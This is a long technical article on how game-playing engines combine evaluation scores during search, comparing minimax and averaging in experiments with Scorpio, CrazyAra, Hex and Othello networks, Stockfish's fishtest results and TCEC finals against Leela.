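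In a final tournament, Shawul let the alpha-beta rollouts finish each line with an ordinary alpha-beta search instead of a quiescence search. With a 16-ply search, the engine's rating rose from −389 to +375, a gain of 764 Elo with the same evaluator and minimax throughout. Ordinary Scorpio scored +357 and the minimax MCTS version −236. So two searches can differ by several hundred Elo even with the same backup rule. Every MCTS version in the comparison was much weaker than the engine it came from.

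### The missing networks

In *MCTS with minmax backup operator?*, fierz asked how the backup rules worked, and Shawul explained them with a position whose six successors score +1, −1, −1, −1, 0 and 0. Minimax gives the position +1. A plain mean gives −0.33, and a mean weighted by visits of 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 2 gives −0.08. He added that averaging suits scores with a high standard deviation, such as the results of random playouts, and minimax suits reliable scores. He considers an evaluator, handwritten or neural, reliable enough for minimax from the first visit.

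Silver and colleagues disputed that last step for neural evaluators, and Scorpio couldn't test it. Shawul confirmed in the same thread that he had used Scorpio's handwritten evaluation, which didn't have the kind of errors that averaging is supposed to cancel. Scorpio also had no *policy network*, the part of an AlphaZero-type network that predicts which moves are likely to be good. These predictions make averaging workable because AlphaZero uses them to direct its visits, and so seldom gives many to obviously bad moves.

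Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, reported in the same thread, in his exchange with Shawul and Muller, that replacing averaging with minimax made his AlphaZero-style shogi engine about 150 Elo weaker at 40 playouts per move. That corresponds to winning 30 percent of the points. He had also tried many backup rules, including mixtures, in early versions of Crazy Stone, and none beat averaging. He didn't say how many games the shogi result was based on, so the precision of the 150 Elo estimate is hard to judge.

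In Coulom's explanation, which doesn't depend on errors cancelling, the search revisits a move it overrates and corrects the score, but it may never return to a move it underrates. An average includes the opponent's inferior replies, so it slightly overrates the move that allows them, and the search keeps visiting that move. Under minimax, one reply that seems to refute a move lowers the move's score at once. If the reply only seemed strong because the network misjudged the resulting position, the search may drop a good move and leave the mistake uncorrected.

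Shawul had seen the same optimism in chess. His averaging version would show a lead of six pawns during an attack on the king when the opponent had only one escape, and the lead vanished on the next move. Muller said that chess scores in general hardly change until the search finds a tactic and then jump, and that an average may need thousands more visits to catch up.

### Search traps

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman had named this problem the *search trap* in 2010. A player falls into one by making a plausible move that lets the opponent force a win within a few plies (seven, for a level-7 trap). In their abstract, which Shawul reproduces in *Search traps in MCTS and chess*, they state that such traps are unlikely in Go but surprisingly common in chess, even in grandmaster games. They add that UCT, the original form of MCTS, fails to identify these traps in chess and spends much of its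 time on play far deeper than the trap.

According to Shawul's account of the measurements, UCT could miss traps of level 5 or 7 even with 50 times as much time as an exhaustive minimax search would need. It might spend 95 percent of that time searching beyond the seventh ply, even though the refutation lay within the first seven plies.

AlphaZero-type engines use a different formula, but it is easy to see how they could fall into the same hole. At each position the search follows the move with the highest value of

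$$Q+c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt N}{1+n}$$

*Q* is the move's average score on a scale from −1 to 1, *P* is the probability that the policy network assigns to it, *N* is the number of visits to the position, *n* is the number of visits to the move, and *c* sets the amount of exploration. Suppose that *c* is 2 and the refutation begins with a queen sacrifice that has a *P* of 0.001 and appears 0.2 worse than the best reply. If we neglect the best reply's small bonus, the search first tries the sacrifice when 2 × 0.001 × √*N* exceeds 0.2, which happens after about 10,000 visits to the position. If the sacrifice still appears 0.2 worse after each visit, its tenth visit comes after about a million visits to the position.

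The backup rule matters only once the search has looked far enough below the sacrifice to see its point. Minimax then changes the evaluation immediately, while an average changes gradually. An alpha-beta search without forward pruning avoids the problem of searching the sacrifice too shallowly, because it searches every move to the same depth. Muller pointed out that alpha-beta with aggressive reductions has the same problem, and Stockfish's futility pruning is an example.

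One participant in the discussion blamed the traps on the random playouts of older MCTS programs, which AlphaZero doesn't use. Shawul answered that Scorpio had no playouts and still fell into traps. Another suggested that AlphaZero's network avoids traps by steering towards sound positions. Shawul doubted this because Leela, in its first months, still overlooked tactics two plies deep, and its policy network alone lost to Stockfish at a search depth of one. Leela's network was still very young then, but any policy network can miss a move whose point only appears several plies later.

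Traps are a problem for the 2017 argument. A static evaluator may score the position after the losing move as good, which is the kind of large error that Silver and colleagues worried about. As in the example of the locked pawns that Black could force open, a minimax search that reaches the end of the trap discards that score, while averaging keeps some of it.

### Objections to the AlphaZero passage

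The Scorpio results led several programmers to criticize the AlphaZero passage. Evert thought it intuitively likely that errors average out, but wrote that this depends on the kind of errors, which the paper had shown nothing about. He also objected that backing up the highest score doesn't imply backing up the largest error. A user called IQ guessed that DeepMind had kept its search simply because it had worked in Go, and that AlphaZero's network would be even stronger with a traditional search. Neither had tested these claims, and the Scorpio results couldn't be used to test them.

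Another participant, Michel, suspected that minimax must average "in some way", since otherwise deeper searches wouldn't give more reliable scores. Shawul replied that the root just takes the score of one leaf. Both had a point, since in the model with 30 noisy replies, the root's score came from one leaf but still varied less with each added ply.

Michel also proposed running Leela's value network under alpha-beta, with Leela's policy network ordering the moves, and comparing the result with Leela.

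Nobody seems to have published that match. The nearest attempt is Allie, an engine that runs Leela's networks. The programmer Adam Treat began it in 2019 to find out whether traditional alpha-beta could work with a neural network (manyoso, 2019, *Allie*). The first versions nevertheless used MCTS much like Leela's, and by November 2020 Allie had settled on a hybrid of minimax and Monte Carlo search. Treat then described the engine as among the strongest in the world, which at least suggests that some minimax over Leela's scores does not greatly weaken play. A user reported that Allie did better than Leela on a set of test positions with the same network (thread opened by gonzochess75, 2020, *New version of Allie v0.6*). Minimax may not be the reason, because the user also called Allie "blazingly fast", and its time management, tree structure and threading all differ from Leela's. Shawul later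 entered a neural-network version of Scorpio in the Top Chess Engine Championship (*Leelenstein Chess*), but nobody seems to have repeated his backup tournament with that version.

The gap has a practical explanation. At cp4space's old figure of 40,000 evaluations a second, Leela's network could score 400,000 positions in ten seconds. With that many evaluations, alpha-beta would reach a depth of about seven plies, assuming perfect move ordering and 35 moves per position. Forward pruning would deepen the search, but the engine would also evaluate positions more slowly, because alpha-beta can't easily supply the large batches that suit graphics processors. If such an engine lost to Leela, the cause could as easily be its shallow search as its backup rule.

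### The same learned evaluator under different searches

Other games are easier to experiment with. In *Minimax Strikes Back*, Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2021) took networks trained by self-play and ran each one under several searches. They focused mainly on *unbounded minimax*, which has no fixed depth. It repeatedly extends the line that currently looks best for both players and updates the scores by minimax. Like MCTS, it grows its tree towards promising moves, so comparing the two comes much closer to isolating the backup rule than comparing MCTS with alpha-beta.

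The Hex experiments used three networks. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The opponent was always MoHex 2.0, a former computer champion. The table gives the share of games won against it at ten seconds per move, with 500 games for each entry.

| Search | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded minimax, most-selected move | 40% | 51% | 34% |
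| Unbounded minimax, highest score | 36% | 47% | 28% |
| Alpha-beta with iterative deepening | 28% | 30% | 16% |
| MCTS without exploration | 28% | 37% | 25% |

The second and last rows make the best comparison here, because MCTS without exploration follows the best average, much as unbounded minimax follows the best minimax score. Minimax is ahead by eight, ten and three percentage points with the three networks, and each entry has a standard error of about two points. With the second network, the difference is about 70 Elo. Minimax's advantage isn't uniform, since MCTS with a little exploration won 29 percent with the third network. The two searches also expand new positions differently, so this isn't a perfect test of the backup rule.

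The top two rows tell us more about error selection. Both searches build the same tree by minimax and differ only in the final choice. One plays the move with the highest score, while the other plays the move that the search selected most often, so a late jump in score isn't enough for a move to be chosen. Playing the most often selected move worked better with all three networks, as you would expect if the highest score at the end of a search is sometimes a mistake that a few more steps would have revealed. This method doesn't average scores below the root, but it uses the history of the search to check the latest maximum.

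Cohen-Solal and Cazenave also tried Breakthrough, a game won by getting a piece across the board, and Othello on two board sizes. The opponent was Polygames, an AlphaZero-type program whose networks had come first or second in a 2020 tournament. The results are wins from 600 games at 1.5 seconds per move.

| Search | Breakthrough | Othello 8×8 | Othello 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded minimax, most-selected move | 66% | 97% | 98% |
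| Unbounded minimax, highest score | 65% | 90% | 71% |
| Alpha-beta with iterative deepening | 28% | 92% | 7% |
| MCTS, best setting in each game | 33% | 75% | 37% |

On the large Othello board, unbounded minimax won 71 percent and alpha-beta 7 percent with the same network and backup rule. As in Scorpio, how a search uses its time can matter more than how it combines scores. The Othello comparison is also uneven because the minimax searches evaluated positions in batches on a graphics processor. The Hex figures above come from runs without batching.

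The larger confound is that the networks were trained with a variant of unbounded minimax that plays its chosen lines out to the end of the game. When this search follows an overrated position, it tends to expose the error, and the corrected minimax score becomes part of the training data. Training had therefore already removed many of the errors that would mislead a maximising search. MCTS had to use networks trained for a different search, and it had no policy network.

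Polygames did have one, and against the full program the advantage of minimax in Breakthrough faded as thinking time increased. Unbounded minimax won 66 percent at 1.5 seconds per move, 46 percent at five and 35 percent at fifteen. The two sides used different networks, so the backup rule may not be the cause, but the clearest experiment in chess shows a similar decline.

### Maximum backups in an AlphaZero-type chess engine

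*Monte Carlo Tree Search-Minimax Hybrid in AlphaZero* (Truong, 2023), a bachelor's thesis at the Technical University of Darmstadt, compared two versions of CrazyAra, an engine with a learned evaluator and a policy network. One version backed up the highest score among a position's successors, from the point of view of the player to move. It played the standard averaging version in chess and in Crazyhouse, a variant in which players can put captured pieces back on the board. Both versions had the same number of nodes, roughly the number of positions in the search tree.

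| Nodes per move | Chess, Elo of the maximum version | Crazyhouse, Elo of the maximum version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +40 | −11 |
| 200 | −10 | −74 |
| 400 | −130 | −168 |
| 800 | −218 | −213 |
| 1,600 | −249 | −272 |

The margins are between 20 and 28 Elo. With 100 nodes, taking the maximum is slightly better than averaging in chess, but with 1,600 it scores only about 19 percent of the points. A milder version kept averages until a position had 700 visits and then switched to the maximum. It was level with the standard engine at 1,500 nodes and 88 Elo behind at 3,600. Delaying the switch until 1,100 visits halved that deficit.

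This is the best experimental support for what Silver and colleagues wrote. The evaluator is a deep network, only the backup rule changes, and maximising gets worse as the search grows, as expected if a larger tree offers more overrated positions to choose from. Truong's explanation is instead that once a move has the highest score, the search keeps returning to the same line and overlooks critical alternatives. The formula that distributes visits was designed for averages, so if its exploration constant stayed at a value that suited averaging, the maximum version was at a disadvantage. When Shawul retuned that constant, his minimax version gained over 200 Elo on its rival. Truong also cites AlphaZero's better scaling against Stockfish in support, but the two programs also had different evaluators.

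The thesis includes a compromise between the two rules, the power mean:

$$M_p=\left(\frac{\sum_c n_c\,x_c^{\,p}}{\sum_c n_c}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here *x<sub>c</sub>* is the score of a successor, shifted so that it can't be negative. With *p* = 1 the power mean is the ordinary weighted average, and as *p* grows it approaches the maximum. In chess, *p* = 6 gained 64 Elo at 100 nodes and lost 40 at 3,200, so the pattern is the same but much weaker. However, *p* = 1.5 lost 51 Elo at 3,200 nodes. It is closer to plain averaging, so it should have lost less than *p* = 6 if moving towards the maximum were the only problem. Truong suspects rounding errors from the shifted scores, and errors of this kind probably caused some of the power mean's losses.

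Another of Truong's experiments, by contrast, supports minimax. The engine scored each new position with a small minimax search, using the same network to score the leaves, instead of taking the network's score of the position directly. It then averaged the results as usual. At 100 nodes in chess, one ply of minimax gained 22 Elo (± 19) and two plies gained 83 (± 35). In Crazyhouse the gains were 39 and 123. A two-ply search in chess picks one score out of perhaps a thousand. If the network's largest errors regularly determined which score was picked, the result should have been worse than with a single direct evaluation, but it was better. The comparison ignores the considerable time the extra evaluations take, so it shows that minimax improved the scores but not that it is worth the extra time.

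When Truong replaced the network's score at new positions with Stockfish 12's handwritten evaluation, without any minimax, the engine fell 491 Elo behind at 100 nodes and 817 behind at 400. Changing the evaluator under an averaging search therefore affected playing strength more than changing the backup rule did at any search size in the thesis.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent publications treat the best backup rule as an open question, or at least as dependent on the game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a rule other than minimax works best even in some zero-sum games, and refers to MCTS. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) lists two advantages that MCTS originally had over minimax: it needs no evaluation function, and it can concentrate on promising lines instead of searching all of them to the same depth. The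 paper does not list cancelling the evaluator's errors as one of them. The first advantage does not matter for an engine with a good network, and unbounded minimax can also concentrate on promising lines.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) maximises over learned scores during training. Without any tree search, a network learns to predict the best score among the positions one move ahead, as judged by the network itself. The method works better than one might expect, given that one overrated position can raise the target for the position before it, and so on back through the game. The evidence includes checks of the learned values and decisions against an oracle, as well as playing strength. But this result is about training, and nobody appears to have repeated Truong's comparison since 2023 with a stronger network, longer searches and separate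 tuning for each rule.

### Which comparisons isolate the backup rule

Four experiments change the backup rule and leave the evaluator alone, or very nearly.

| Experiment | Evaluator | Policy network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shawul, chess | handwritten | no | minimax ahead by 619 Elo |
| Coulom, shogi | learned | yes | averaging ahead by about 150 Elo |
| Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, Hex | learned | no | minimax mostly ahead, by up to about 70 Elo |
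| Truong, chess | learned | yes | minimax ahead by 40 Elo at 100 nodes, averaging by 249 at 1,600 |

Learned errors alone don't explain when averaging does better, because minimax did better in Hex, one of the three experiments with networks. Whether the engine had a policy network fits the results better. Both engines without one did better with minimax, and both engines with one did better with averaging, except in Truong's smallest searches. This makes sense, because averaging's main weakness is that bad moves distort the average, and a policy network keeps them out. Four experiments in three games are too few to settle the question, and the Hex networks had learned from minimax, which may have favored it.

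Two other comparisons changed the evaluator but kept the search the same. Stockfish's 2020 test of the first NNUE network used alpha-beta, and Truong's swap used averaging. The learned evaluator won both comparisons. Running a handwritten and a learned evaluator under both backup rules in one engine would show whether minimax performs worse relative to averaging when the errors come from a network, but none of these projects did that.

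Coulom's and Truong's engines are the closest to the situation that Silver and colleagues described, but they are very different from Stockfish. Truong's longest searches had a few thousand nodes, while Stockfish examines tens of millions of positions a second with a far smaller network. Stockfish's developers also couldn't test averaging by simply switching to it, because alpha-beta leaves most positions with only a bound on their score, and averaging requires the scores themselves. They would have to use NNUE in a search that stores a full score for every position it visits, without the cutoffs that let Stockfish search so deeply.

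## Stockfish's own test games

Nobody has published a match between Stockfish and a copy that averages evaluations. But Stockfish's developers have played many millions of games between versions of the engine, and some of these show how much the network's errors weaken it under alpha-beta search.

### How fishtest accepts a change

A proposed change normally has to win games before it becomes part of Stockfish. The games run on fishtest, a public system that spreads them over volunteers' computers. The changed version first plays the current one with 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move. If it passes, the two play again with 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, according to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*. A maintainer can still reject the change, for instance because it makes the code too complicated.

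Fishtest uses a sequential test, so the number of games is not fixed in advance. After each batch of games, the test compares two hypotheses, and it stops when the evidence for one is strong enough. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that games are counted in pairs, with five possible results per pair. If an opening favors White and each version wins its game as White, the pair is tied.

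Let *t* be the new version's average score minus one half, divided by the standard deviation of a single game's score (which fishtest estimates from the pairs). For small differences, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio after *N* games is approximately

$$\mathrm{LLR}\approx N\,(t_1-t_0)\Big(t-\frac{t_0+t_1}{2}\Big)$$

where *t*<sub>0</sub> and *t*<sub>1</sub> are the two hypotheses. The change passes at +2.94 and fails at −2.94. Since 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 19, a change that matches one of the hypotheses exactly gets the wrong verdict 5 percent of the time.

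Fishtest defines the hypotheses in *normalized Elo*, which is *t* multiplied by about 347. They are 0 and 2 for short games and 0.5 and 2.5 for longer ones, according to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. In current test games, two points of normalized Elo equal roughly one ordinary Elo point.

Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0642* (2026) records that a network the developers accepted in May 2026 won 8,549, lost 8,231 and drew 15,220 of 32,000 short games. That gives *t* = 0.0190, and the formula yields 32,000 × 0.00576 × 0.0161 = 2.96, just enough to pass. The test with longer games took 149,646 games. The network led by about 3.5 Elo in the short games and 1.3 in the longer ones.

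By the same approximation, a change that makes no difference passes the first test one time in 20 and both tests about one time in 1,700. The published gains still tend to be too high, because only changes that pass are reported as gains. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* warns that the measured progress between two versions is typically smaller than the sum of the gains from the individual changes.

Removing code has easier conditions. The hypotheses are then −1.75 and 0.25, so a neutral simplification passes each test about nine times in ten.

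### Networks have to win games

Developers test new networks the same way they test changes to the search. They upload the network, make it the default in a copy of Stockfish and let that copy play. How well the network reproduces its training labels doesn't affect the result.

A network can fit its labels closely and still play weakly. The small network in *sable chess net* correlated with its teacher's scores at about 0.93 but played 165 Elo worse than the handwritten evaluator it was meant to replace. Its developer blamed the inputs, which recorded where pieces stood but not where they could go, so error selection may not explain the result.

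A network with rare but huge errors can have a low training loss, but it would probably fail on fishtest, because both sides play with the search that selects those errors. So fishtest filters against the kind of error that Silver and colleagues described in 2017, but only by comparing networks. It favors the network that suffers less from error selection, and two networks that suffer equally will look equally good.

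### The network against the handwritten evaluator

The August 2020 comparison is still the closest thing to a controlled test of a learned evaluator under alpha-beta, since both sides used Stockfish's search. In the 60,000 short games, the network version won 24,193 and lost 8,543, even though it searched more slowly. According to the Stockfish wiki, the network version typically searches at half the speed of the version with the handwritten evaluator.

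A later experiment helps estimate the effect of that handicap. The developers took a build from August 2023 and switched off the incremental updates of the first layer. This left the evaluation scores unchanged but made the engine 46 percent slower. It lost about 68 Elo (± 9.5) at the longer time control, according to Stockfish's *Useful data*. If the handicap in 2020 reduced the engine's strength by about as much, the first network would have led by about 160 Elo at equal speed. This is a rough estimate because the two experiments used different versions and time controls.

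Stockfish's announcement also reports a second match, of 40,000 games, with twice the time and eight parallel threads on each side. The network's lead over the handwritten evaluator grew with the extra search, from about 131 to 156 in normalized Elo, calculated from the pair results. It should have shrunk if a bigger search finds more overrated positions. The network also won 4.8 games for every loss, up from 2.8 in the first match. Its lead in ordinary Elo fell from 92.8 to 89.5, but the share of draws rose from 45 to 61 percent, which reduces Elo differences.

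Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, came out a month after the merge. The project expected it to win at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against version 11. In very fast games it was 174 to 217 Elo stronger than version 11, depending on the openings, whereas version 11 had gained only about 30 Elo over version 10.

When the developers removed the handwritten evaluator in 2023, it was about 250 Elo weaker than the network, according to the wiki. Part of that gap is probably because the developers had spent three years tuning the search around the network, so the search no longer suited the handwritten evaluator.

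These results rule out the strongest reading of the 2017 passage, that a non-linear evaluator's errors would cancel its advantages under alpha-beta. They can't show whether averaging would have produced stronger play with the same network, because neither side used it.

### Gains from release to release

| Release | Opponent | Largest gain the project reports |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 50 Elo |
| 17 | 16 | 46 Elo |
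| 18 | 17 | 46 Elo |
| 19 | 18 | 44 Elo |

The figures come from the announcements for versions 16, 17, 18 and 19. Each figure compares a release with an earlier version of Stockfish and is given as "up to" that amount. The intermediate release 16.1 gained up to 27 Elo on its predecessor, and 17.1 gained up to 20, but the figures for versions 17 and 18 already include those gains.

The four numbers may be so steady only because of the release policy. As Pohl (2026) understood it in *SF18 finally coming*, the developers wait until the lead over the last full release reaches 100 points of normalized Elo. That is somewhat over 40 ordinary Elo points with the openings they use. Guier (2025), in *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!*, quoted leads of 44.8 and 40.5 Elo over version 17, each ± 1.3, two months before version 18 appeared.

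It would also be a mistake to add the gains up and read the total as playing strength in general. Two good engines draw nearly every game from a balanced opening, so fishtest starts games from positions in which one side is already better. With such openings, version 17 beat version 14 by 164 Elo at the longer time control. With more balanced ones the same two versions were 72 Elo apart. Time is a more stable measure. In the games with 10 seconds, version 14 needed about six times as long as version 17 to play equally well, and in the games with 60 seconds about sixteen times as long. (The second factor is an extrapolation, since the tests stopped at eight times.)

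### Whether more search hurts

Stockfish played better with more computing power in its own test games, although some of the theoretical models predicted that minimax over faulty scores makes worse decisions as it searches deeper. With eight threads, it beat the one-thread version by 327 Elo (± 15) in short games, with 1,606 wins, 15 losses and 540 draws. In longer games its lead was 179 Elo (± 14), and more than half of the games were draws. A one percent speedup added about 2.1 Elo in short games and 1.4 in longer ones.

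*Useful data* doesn't give the Stockfish version used in these tests, and the speed figures go with acceptance limits that fishtest no longer uses. The tests and the speed figures probably both date from before Stockfish used the network. They show that more search helped Stockfish, but that may be true only with the handwritten evaluator.

Other measurements definitely include the network. The developers let many versions play against themselves with a 20 percent advantage in time for one side.

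| Version | Evaluator | Elo from 20% time odds | In normalized Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | handwritten | 39 ± 9 | 67 |
| 11 | handwritten | 34 ± 9 | 58 |
| 12 | network | 30 ± 8 | 60 |
| 15 | network | 32 ± 8 | 64 |
| 17.1 | network | 29 ± 4 | 56 |

Extra time helped the engine about as much after the network was added as before. In a separate series of very fast games, however, the value of the same time advantage fell from just over 40 Elo for version 11 to about 25 for version 15. The simpler explanation is that a better player has less left to gain. The drop could also mean that a maximising search benefits less from a learned evaluator, but extra time never made the engine play worse.

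The test that comes closest to the theory compared search depths one ply apart. Searching 2 plies beat searching 1 by 170 Elo, 8 beat 7 by 191, 12 beat 11 by 89, and 18 beat 17 by 52. Every added ply up to 18 made the engine stronger. The Stockfish version is again not given.

Stockfish shows no game-tree pathology at the depths tested. Deeper search could still do hidden harm. For example, an extra ply could gain 80 Elo from better tactics and lose 30 from overrated leaf positions, and the match would show only the net gain of 50.

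### What exact endgame knowledge adds

Endgames allow a more direct check, because Stockfish can look up positions in tablebases during its search. Tablebases also affect positions with more pieces than they cover. In the earlier example of the wrong-coloured bishop, an engine with tablebases would detect the draw before exchanging into it.

The developers therefore ran short games between two copies of the same version, one with tablebases for up to six pieces and one without.

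| Version | Evaluator | Gain from tablebases, Elo | Extra points per 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | handwritten | 15.8 ± 1.5 | 23 |
| 12 | network | 7.2 ± 1.4 | 10 |
| 13 | network | 11.1 ± 1.4 | 16 |
| 14 | network | 7.3 ± 1.4 | 11 |
| 15 | network | 2.7 ± 1.4 | 4 |
| 17.1 | network | 1.3 ± 1.5 | 2 |

Tablebases added between 14 and 17 Elo to each of versions 6 to 10, but only about half that to the first version with a network. The gain rose again with version 13, which nobody explains, and then nearly disappeared. Over 50,000 games, version 17.1 with tablebases won 182 more games than version 17.1 without them, a difference that could be chance.

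Before Stockfish had the network, its mistakes about small endings lost it about 23 points per 1,000 games against a copy that made no such mistakes. By version 15, they lost it about 4. The network surely still misjudges many of these positions, but the errors rarely survive the search and change a result. This is good evidence that the search does not often select harmful errors in and just before such endings.

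Looking up a position in the tablebases takes time, and the test of version 17.1 read them from a fast disk, whereas the earlier tests kept them in memory. The lookup time could have cancelled out a small benefit. More importantly, the tablebases only cover positions with up to six pieces, so they can't correct a misjudged middlegame or a ten-piece fortress that never gets traded down to six.

### The second network

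Stockfish had a second network for two years, and its history shows what test games can miss. Linmiao Xu added it in January 2024. Its first layer had 128 sums, compared with 2,560 in the main network a few months earlier, and it was trained only on positions with a large difference in material, according to his note in Bandihole (2024), *Dual NNUE-new leaf in Stockfish dev*. Version 16.1 was the first release to include it, to quickly score what the Stockfish announcement called "positions that are easily decided".

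The exact score hardly matters in such positions, and the engine uses the time it saves to search others. In June 2024 Xu changed the threshold so that the engine used the small network more often, especially with few pawns on the board. That version passed tests of 112,608 short games and 108,288 longer ones (Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240601-1756* (2024)) and gained about 1.4 Elo.

However, as the main network improved, the smaller one fell behind and never received version 18's threat inputs. In May 2026 the developer anematode proposed removing the small network, and Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026) gives the test results.

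| Test of the version without the small network | Games | Wins | Losses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short time control | 33,696 | 8,492 | 8,795 | −3.1 Elo |
| Very long time control | 386,998 | 99,181 | 99,760 | −0.5 Elo |

The developers removed the network even though the change failed both tests under the easier conditions for simplifications. This was unusual, and two weeks later they reverted another change because the committed code had not passed its required tests (Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641* (2026)).

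One reason to remove the small network was the work of maintaining and training two networks. Anematode also argued that the small network's scores were weakening the engine. Removing it slowed the engine by about 2.5 percent, which alone should have lost more Elo than the tests showed. The old speed figures predict a loss of about 5 Elo in short games and 3.6 in 60-second games. The main network's better scores seem to have made up for part of the lost speed.

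In one of the very long test games, a developer found a fortress that the current version seemed to misjudge. The difference in material was above the threshold, so every position in the fortress went to the small network, and a deeper search only collected more scores from that network. As with the locked pawns earlier, averaging those scores would not have helped. The announcement of version 19 mentions that the engine became stronger in positions where the small network had underperformed, but it doesn't mention the failed tests.

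Fishtest's results were accurate for the average position. The small network saved time in millions of positions where using it did no harm, and this outweighed its mistakes in a few others. The developers would have kept it based on the test scores alone, but they learned of the fortress because somebody looked at a game.

### Weaknesses that both versions share

The fortress points to a general weakness of self-play tests, which can miss errors that both versions share. If both overrate the same kind of position, each will benefit from the other's mistake about as often as it suffers from its own, and the match will end level. Playing more matches may not reveal the error, even if they are all fair.

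The objection applies more to some tests than others. In 2020 the two sides used different evaluators, so each could in principle exploit the other's errors, but they shared a search and would both have missed whatever it prunes. In the tablebase tests, only one side has access to the exact results of small endings, so the two sides share no blind spot there. The objection is strongest for the gains between recent releases, where both sides use closely related neural networks.

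Ratings from outside the project offer a partial check on its own tests. The rating list of Computer Chess Index (2026) puts version 12 ahead of version 11 by 168, 105 and 90 points at its three time controls, from shortest to longest. Version 18 leads version 17 by 31, 10 and 27 points, less than the 46 that the project reports. Ratings depend on the openings and the opponents, according to the Stockfish wiki, and the list's openings may produce more draws, so the smaller leads don't prove that self-play hid a weakness.

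Short games also limit what these tests can detect. In November 2024 the developers reverted a change to the search after it did worse at a very long time control. The change had also lost about a third of an Elo point over 680,000 games at the usual long time control (Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20241113-1909* (2024)). The developers now run some tests at very long time controls, which would help expose errors that only a large search selects.

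Rare weaknesses can survive these tests even after someone writes a fix. Suppose a flaw makes Stockfish lose half a point in one game out of 1,000, and a developer fixes it without slowing the program down. The fixed version would score 50.05 percent against the old one, a lead of 0.35 Elo. If results varied as much as in the network test above, it would pass the short test about 27 percent of the time and the longer one about 9 percent, so it would pass both about one time in 40. An opponent who knew of the flaw and could steer games towards it might make Stockfish lose half a point in every game.

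## Tournament results against engines that average

Leela Chess Zero is a more independent opponent for Stockfish than the near-copies it meets on fishtest, because Leela has a different network and averages scores. The two engines have met in 13 finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which many people regard as the unofficial computer chess world championship, and in many events on Chess.com.

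### How the championships work

A TCEC season starts with several leagues, and the top two engines of the highest league then play a 100-game match called the Superfinal. Under the rules that TCEC published around the end of 2018, the match uses 50 set openings, and each engine plays every opening once as White and once as Black. The engines can't use their own opening books or think during the opponent's turn, but they can consult tablebases. The organisers end a game early as a win only if both engines' scores have shown a lead of at least ten pawns for five moves, so one engine's mistaken score can't decide the game. In 2021 each engine had two hours plus 10 seconds per move, according to Lichess' *TCEC Season 21 Superfinal*.

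As on fishtest, most of the openings are chosen to favour one side. According to TCEC, two closely matched engines would draw almost 90 percent of long games from balanced positions. If 95 of 100 games were drawn, the champion might win three games and the loser two, a result that would be mostly luck. Jeroen Noomen, who chooses the openings for the Superfinal, therefore includes some in which one side can only hope to hold a draw. He aimed for 65 to 80 percent draws, but the share has since fallen, to 43 percent in 2025.

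Chess.com's championship uses faster time controls. When the site introduced its current format, the final had 200 games from 100 hand-picked openings, with 15 minutes per side plus 5 seconds per move (*Live Now*). The site now holds separate events at several speeds. The slowest is the Classical Cup, with 16-game matches at 30 minutes per side plus 5 seconds per move (*CCC Classical Cup 4*).

### Thirteen finals

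*Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, published by TCEC's organiser, Chessdom, lists all the finals that Stockfish won. Adding the two that Leela won gives the following record between Stockfish and Leela.

| Season | Ended | Stockfish's evaluator | Score, Stockfish–Leela | Stockfish's wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Feb 2019 | handwritten | 50.5–49.5 | 10, 81, 9 |
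| 15 | May 2019 | handwritten | 46.5–53.5 | 7, 79, 14 |
| 17 | Apr 2020 | handwritten | 47.5–52.5 | 12, 71, 17 |
| 18 | Jul 2020 | handwritten | 53.5–46.5 | 23, 61, 16 |
| 19 | Oct 2020 | network | 54.5–45.5 | 18, 73, 9 |
| 20 | Feb 2021 | network | 53–47 | 14, 78, 8 |
| 21 | Aug 2021 | network | 56–44 | 19, 74, 7 |
| 23 | Nov 2022 | network | 58.5–41.5 | 27, 63, 10 |
| 24 | Apr 2023 | network | 52–48 | 20, 64, 16 |
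| 25 | Oct 2023 | network | 52–48 | 27, 50, 23 |
| 26 | Jun 2024 | network | 57–43 | 31, 52, 17 |
| 27 | Jan 2025 | network | 58.5–41.5 | 35, 47, 18 |
| 28 | Sep 2025 | network | 57.5–42.5 | 36, 43, 21 |

Stockfish scored 198 points to Leela's 202 over 400 games with its handwritten evaluator. With the network, it has scored 499 to 401 over 900 games, a lead of about 38 Elo, and has won all nine finals.

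The network does not explain the whole change. Stockfish won Season 18 by seven points, a month before the merge, and won the Season 19 final by nine. Leela had also improved between the two finals, so the margin grew less than the first network's 93 Elo gain over the handwritten evaluator in fast games might suggest. The Season 19 match was still level at game 51. Stockfish pulled away when the openings became more lopsided, because it won more of its better positions than Leela did.

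A single final is also an imprecise measure of strength. Leela Chess Zero's own record lists Stockfish's lead as 14 ± 49 Elo in both Season 24 and Season 25. That margin seems to treat all games as independent, but the engines play each opening from both sides, which cancels some of the luck, so the true margin is probably smaller. Accidents also affect the score. My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) reports that Leela lost a drawn position on time, probably because of a bug. Leela scored half a point less as a result, in a match it lost by 15 points.

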